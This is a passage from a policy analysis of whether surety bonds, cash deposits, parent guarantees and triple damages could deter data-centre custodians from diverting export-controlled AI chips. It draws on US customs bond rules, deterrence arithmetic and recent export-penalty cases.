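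The custodian owes the full damages, but the surety has promised to pay only up to the bond amount. Section 113.13 of *CBP Bonds*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what CBP considers when deciding whether that amount is enough. CBP looks at the company's record of paying duties on time, obeying demands to return goods, and honouring earlier bonds. It also considers the value and nature of the goods, how closely it will supervise them, and any other information in the application.

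These factors would suit chips quite well. A data centre with daily attestation and an outside company holding the second key could post a smaller bond than one that BIS can visit only twice a year. A new company would have to post a larger bond because it has no track record.

The bonds that customs requires can be tiny. A 2024 CBP guide set the minimum for a custodian at $25,000, according to Sheppard's *CBP Releases Guide on Bond Amounts Standardization* (2024). Axcess Surety's *Customs Bonds*, a broker's guide, adds that for warehouses this minimum applies to each building. CBP can ask for more, but if it accepted the minimum for the machine parts and a custodian with no money lost them, it would collect only $25,000 of the $1,000,000 it was owed. Epoch's Megaspeed valuation implies $34,000 per processor, so a $25,000 bond would not cover even one.

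Small bonds work in customs because most importers stay in business and pay their bills. They worked badly for anti-dumping duties, which the government charges on goods sold at unfairly low prices and may increase long after the goods arrive. Some importers had disappeared by the time the final bill came. According to CBP's *Monetary Guidelines for Setting Bond Amounts for Importations*, a growing collection problem led the agency in 2004 to require bonds larger than its usual 10 percent of a year's duties for some of these goods. A chip bond would face the same problem from the start, because the companies most likely to lose chips are also the most likely to disappear.

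US Customs and Border Protection reviews bonds periodically and gives a company 15 days to fix one that is too small, although it can demand cash or an extra bond immediately. Fifteen days would be too long for a data centre that has just received $300 million of new servers, so the larger bond should be in force before they arrive.

CBP also reduces many claims after making them. Congress lets it cancel a claim in return for a smaller payment, and a custodian normally has 60 days to petition for this relief. CBP may be lenient if the goods turn up, if the problem was clerical, or if the company has a good record. BIS would need the same discretion, because it would be absurd to charge $816,000 when a clerk had assigned eight chips to the wrong building. But if BIS routinely accepted small payments for chips that were still missing, the bond could no longer deter custodians from losing or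 diverting them.

### Making diversion unprofitable

Suppose a custodian can gain *g* by diverting a chip. BIS detects the loss with probability *p*, and the custodian then pays *L*. If it keeps the proceeds whether or not BIS catches it, its average profit is:

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − L) = g − pL

Diversion loses money on average only if *pL*, the chance of detection times the sum actually recovered, is greater than the gain, *g*.

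The gain from reselling a chip in China depends on prices there, which vary. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that buyers there were paying about 50 percent more than the American price for servers with eight B200s. On a $34,000 chip, a 50 percent premium would be $17,000. A front company could gain much more by buying the chip on credit, selling it for $51,000 and disappearing without paying the supplier.

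| What the custodian pays if caught | Detection needed if it gains $17,000 | Detection needed if it gains $51,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $102,000 (triple value) | More than 17% | More than 50% |
| $34,000 (single value) | More than 50% | No rate is enough |
| $3,400 (a tenth of the value) | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

The percentages for an owner depend only on the premium, so they would be the same for a $40,000 chip that sold for $60,000 in China. Triple damages make a large difference only if BIS collects them. If BIS routinely settled for a tenth of the triple amount, a custodian would pay $10,200 on a gain of $17,000 and would profit even if BIS caught it every time.

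Epoch's middle guess was that a quarter of chip diversion has come to light. At that rate, single-value damages would cost a smuggler an average of $8,500 per diverted chip, half the gain, while triple damages would cost $25,500. At Epoch's lowest guess, 10 percent, even triple damages would average less than the gain. A bond ought to raise the detection rate, because BIS would only have to show that a chip was missing, and regular attestation would make a missing chip hard to hide for long. Triple value looks like a reasonable starting point, though nobody has measured detection under such a scheme.

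The calculation treats the custodian as a company that cares only about money. Its managers may worry more about prison, in which case smaller damages would be enough to deter them. But prison is less of a threat to a manager who lives in a country that will not extradite, or who has found someone else to sign the papers.

*L* must also come from the custodian's own funds. If a surety pays BIS $34,000 and can recover only $3,400 from the custodian, the government is paid but the custodian still profits by $13,600 from smuggling. A bond requirement deters such a custodian only if the surety refuses to issue the bond or takes enough collateral first.

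### Custodians with little to lose

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 and called it "the judgment proof problem". A company cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores any liability beyond its assets. It will take too few precautions and buy too little insurance, because part of the benefit would go to its creditors.

Suppose a custodian holds 10,000 chips worth $340 million and has $10 million of its own. For $3 million a year, it could hire guards who would cut the annual chance of losing all the chips from 2 percent to 1 percent. If damages equal the value of the lost chips, the guards would save a well-funded company an average of $3.4 million a year and would be worth hiring. This custodian would not hire them, because it cannot lose more than $10 million and they would save it an average of only $100,000 a year. It would also have little financial reason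 not to sell the chips illegally, since selling them all would bring in $170 million more than a legal sale and BIS could take at most $10 million of the company's own assets.

The vegetable oil fraud of 1963 shows that a company can belong to a wealthy group and still be unable to meet its obligations. Anthony De Angelis, a commodities dealer, had borrowed against the oil. Lenders accepted his warehouse receipts because they carried the American Express name, but a small warehousing subsidiary had issued them. It had nowhere near enough money to honour them, and the fraud bankrupted it.

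American Express had a good argument that it did not owe its subsidiary's debts. But it also sold traveller's cheques, which depend on public trust, so it had a reputation to protect. It eventually paid the creditors about $60 million, less than half of what they had lost. If the custodian were a shell company in Kuala Lumpur, BIS could not count on a parent with a similar reason to pay.

The subsidiary also earned only modest fees for vouching for oil worth many times its own capital, so the immediate harm of losing a customer worried it more than the seemingly remote risk of missing oil. An independent chip custodian would be in much the same position, so BIS should set a minimum level of capital for custodians that rises with the value of the chips they hold.

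### How much sureties could carry

At $34,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would hold $3.4 billion of hardware. Triple damages on all of it would come to $10.2 billion. Few companies could guarantee sums this large.

The Treasury sets an underwriting limit for each insurer it accepts as a surety on federal bonds, equal to 10 percent of the insurer's capital and surplus. In the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *List of Certified Companies* (2024), only National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, had a limit above $3.4 billion, and its limit was $21.9 billion. The next largest limits were State Farm Fire's, at $2.3 billion, and Liberty Mutual's, at $1.9 billion. The seven largest companies after National Indemnity could together barely have covered $10.2 billion, and two of them also belong to Berkshire Hathaway.

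The limits apply to each bond separately, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Department Circular 570* (2026) lets an insurer exceed its limit if reinsurers, other insurers or another approved arrangement protect the excess. The Treasury has also made more reinsurers eligible. According to U.S. Treasury's *Surety Companies Doing Business With the United States* (2024), companies that commented on the change expected it to increase the reinsurance available to sureties, particularly smaller ones. But an insurer that is allowed to write a large bond may not want to. State Farm Fire, for example, mostly insures homes, and nobody knows whether it would want to guarantee servers in Johor.

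The American surety industry is small compared with the value of AI hardware. Merchants Bonding's *2025 Annual Report* lists premiums of $305.1 million and a market share of 2.6 percent as of the third quarter, which implies nearly $12 billion in premiums for the industry. If BIS required single-value bonds for 10 million chips, sureties would have to guarantee $340 billion. Even at a 1 percent fee, custodians would pay $3.4 billion a year, more than a quarter of what the industry collects now.

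Sureties are profitable enough to consider this business. In 2024 they had a net profit margin of 45.6 percent, and claims took about a fifth of premiums in the first nine months of 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. Data centre construction is already creating demand for surety bonds, as AM Best's *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for U.S. Surety Insurers* reports, so some insurers know the industry. However, a total loss at one large site, at single value, would exceed the roughly $2.35 billion that all American sureties together made from underwriting in 2024.

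Axcess Surety estimates that a customs bond usually costs about 1 to 4 percent of its amount. At 1 percent, a surety that could recover nothing from the custodian would lose money if such a site failed more than once a century, even before paying its own staff. It would probably want to charge more than 1 percent, at least until it had some experience of how often chips go missing.

A single-value bond at these rates would cost the custodian $340 to $1,360 per chip per year. A chip that earns $2.50 an hour brings in at most $21,900 a year, so the bond would take up to about 6 percent of revenue. Triple-value cover at a 4 percent rate would take nearly 19 percent of revenue, which many cloud companies could not afford.

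Recent experience with tariffs suggests that even much smaller increases in bond size are painful. CBP generally sets an importer's continuous bond at 10 percent of the duties, taxes and fees for the past 12 months, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. A company that imports $20 million of goods a year at a 2.5 percent duty owes $500,000 and needs a $50,000 bond. If the duty rises to 25 percent, the company eventually needs a $500,000 bond for the same goods. The tariff increases of 2025 and 2026 raised the bonds many importers needed, and a surety that once asked for little more than a credit check may want financial statements and collateral for the larger amount. A single-value bond for one large data centre would be 6,800 times as large as the $500,000 bond.

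A surety would also worry about losing many chips at once. It can spread the risk of one warehouse burning down by backing a thousand warehouses. But a foreign government could seize every data centre in its territory on the same day, or a flaw in one chip model could make attestation worthless everywhere. A bond would need special terms for such events, probably with the US government carrying part of the risk.

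#### Covering part of the stock

BIS could avoid much of the problem by sizing the bond to the number of chips that could plausibly disappear before anyone could act. If daily attestation and a second key made it very unlikely that a custodian with 100,000 chips could remove more than 10,000, BIS could require a triple-value bond on only 10,000, which would come to $1.02 billion. Eight companies on the 2024 list could each have written that bond alone. The custodian would still owe triple damages on every missing chip, but the surety would owe no more than the bond amount.

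Partial cover suits a company that has other assets and intends to stay in business, but not a front company, which may well remove all its chips. A newcomer with 2,000 chips should have to cover all of them, with a bond of $204 million, three times their value. Dozens of insurers could write a bond that size within their limits, but few would do so for a company with no history unless someone else put up security.

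### Other ways to secure the debt

Cash is the simplest form of security. Customs law already lets CBP demand a deposit, and a deposit deters even a company with no other assets because its own money is at stake. But a full single-value deposit would require a cloud company to put up the price of every chip again after buying it. Borrowing $3.4 billion for the deposit at 8 percent would cost $272 million a year in interest, twice the premium on the most expensive surety bond for the same amount. Cash makes more sense for a small part of the total. A 10 percent deposit from the newcomer with 2,000 chips would be $6.8 million, which would at least filter out applicants with no money.

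A parent guarantee would work well for Amazon or Microsoft. Cloud groups often put chips in separate subsidiaries to make borrowing easier, and without a guarantee BIS might have a claim only against a subsidiary whose sole assets were the missing servers. A guarantee would legally oblige the parent to pay, so BIS would not have to rely on the parent's conscience, as the creditors of 1963 did. The guarantee is less useful if the parent is abroad, because BIS might have to sue in a foreign court. BIS could ask such a parent for a letter of credit from an American bank.

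Custodians could also insure one another, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator buys $500 million of insurance for its site and promises to contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. A chip pool could also be large without holding much cash, and every member would have a reason to monitor the others. But if 50 members shared every loss equally, a member that diverted its own chips would bear only 2 percent of the damages, which would make smuggling cheaper for it. To prevent this, the pool would have to pay BIS first and then pursue the defaulter for the whole sum.

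The last source of security is the custodian's remaining chips. If a custodian lost 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, triple damages would be $102 million, which BIS could cover by taking 3,000 of the other 9,000 if they still sold for the original price. A legal claim on the chips would cost the custodian nothing until it defaulted. But the claim would be worthless if every chip were gone, and old chips might sell for very little. Lenders to cloud companies often have first claim on the hardware, and would charge more if BIS's claim came before theirs.

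No single form of security is good enough for every custodian. A large American cloud provider could reasonably give a parent guarantee and a modest surety bond. A new foreign company should have to cover its whole stock with cash and a surety bond, even if this keeps some honest newcomers out. This would favour the biggest companies, so BIS would need to let custodians qualify for smaller bonds after several years of clean inventories, as section 113.13 allows.

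### Export penalties and the question of fault

BIS can already penalize companies for illegal exports, and recent cases show how much the penalty depends on what the company did afterwards. In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay about $36.2 million for sending roughly $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence, according to BIS. Bosch had reported the violations itself and cooperated with the investigation, and its penalty was about half the value of the goods. Applied Materials, by contrast, paid twice the value of what it shipped.

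For chips with a 50 percent premium in China, a smuggler that BIS caught every time would still break even under a penalty like Bosch's. A penalty like Applied Materials' would deter smuggling if BIS detected more than a quarter of diverted chips. Bosch was not very comparable to a smuggler, and its sensors also went into ordinary phones and cars. But the discount shows that getting companies to confess conflicts with making violations unprofitable.

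The design software company Cadence paid BIS $95 million in July 2025 after admitting that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred American technology to builders of military supercomputers. It also agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit $45 million. All three companies are large, easy to find and able to pay. A bond would speed up collection from companies like these but otherwise do little to improve it.

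Triple damages would also exceed the usual ceiling on export penalties, which for a large transaction is twice its value. The government could argue that the damages are not a penalty imposed by BIS, because the custodian agrees to them in a contract. When a custodian argues in court that such damages are a penalty, Customs can cite a specific law on bonds. BIS would be wise to ask Congress for a similar law, since judges dislike contract damages that look like punishment.

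The harder choice is whether a careful custodian should pay at all. Under strict liability, it owes damages for a missing chip even if it took every sensible precaution. BIS then has very little to prove, and the custodian has a reason to take precautions that no inspector would notice, such as moving an employee with gambling debts away from the loading dock. But an honest company could owe billions after an armed robbery, and its surety would charge for that risk.

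A defence of due care would be fairer to a custodian who was robbed, but it would bring back the litigation that the bond is supposed to avoid. After every loss, lawyers would argue about whether the cameras were good enough. A dishonest custodian would keep its security certificates in order, and inspectors, who can check locks and paperwork, may never learn who told the thieves when the guards changed shift.

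BIS could split the damages. The custodian would owe the value of a missing chip, $34,000, and would also owe the other $68,000 unless it proved it had taken proper care and reported the loss promptly. A custodian that staged a robbery to earn a $17,000 premium would then lose $17,000 per chip even if everyone believed its story. Honest custodians could insure the first part more cheaply and would have good reason to report losses early. The exceptions for proven accidents such as fires would still apply.

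### What the money is for

A surety can cover unpaid customs duty, but no payment can undo what the new owner of a smuggled chip uses it for. In most cases BIS cannot estimate the harm, because one chip among thousands in a foreign data centre has no measurable effect by itself.

A determined buyer could also pay enough to make diversion worthwhile despite the bond. Suppose BIS detects half of all diversion and collects triple damages. A custodian that owns its chips would then expect to pay $51,000 in damages for each chip it diverts, so it would want at least $85,000 from the buyer, two and a half times the ordinary price. Many Chinese start-ups would give up at that price, but a government that badly wanted 10,000 chips might pay the extra $510 million. The bond would therefore reduce smuggling by raising the price of smuggled chips, but it would have the least effect on the buyers that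 are BIS's main concern.

One reply is that the payment matters less than the monitoring it encourages. A surety with $204 million at risk has reason to investigate a custodian before signing and to keep watching it afterwards. Customs law lets a surety stop accepting new obligations, normally with 30 days' notice, while it remains liable for old ones. A chip bond could work the same way, provided that the surety stayed liable for every chip already in custody until another surety took over. The notice would give BIS an early warning, since a surety that wants to drop a custodian has probably noticed a problem.

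Ordinary customs bonds give only weak support for the idea that sureties would screen custodians well. Axcess Surety says the most popular ones usually require little information and are approved very quickly. Sureties ask more questions about very large bonds, but mainly about finances, because they want to be repaid after a default. A surety may prefer a rich custodian with a dubious customer to an honest one with no assets. Sureties would therefore be better at keeping out companies without assets than at catching dishonest ones with money.

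Keeping out empty companies would still be valuable. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, worth about $4.6 billion at $34,000 each. With a bond requirement, someone would have had to guarantee a large part of that sum for a young Singaporean company before the first processor left the factory. An insurer would have wanted to know where the money came from, who the customers were and which buildings would house the servers. It might well have refused, in which case the chips would not have shipped.

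For established companies, losing access to chips is the greater threat. A cloud provider with 100,000 chips, each earning $2.50 an hour, could take in about $2.2 billion a year. It would gain $1.7 million by diverting 100 of them and risk triple damages of $10.2 million, but neither sum would matter much to it. It could lose most of its business if BIS withdrew its licence or Nvidia refused to sell it the next generation of chips.

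The strength of that threat depends on how willing BIS is to carry it out. Shutting down a big cloud provider would hurt thousands of innocent customers, and cutting off a company with close ties to a friendly government would cause a diplomatic row. BIS has already let data centres keep using unlicensed chips. Officials who would hesitate to close a data centre over 100 missing chips might be willing to bill its owner $10.2 million.
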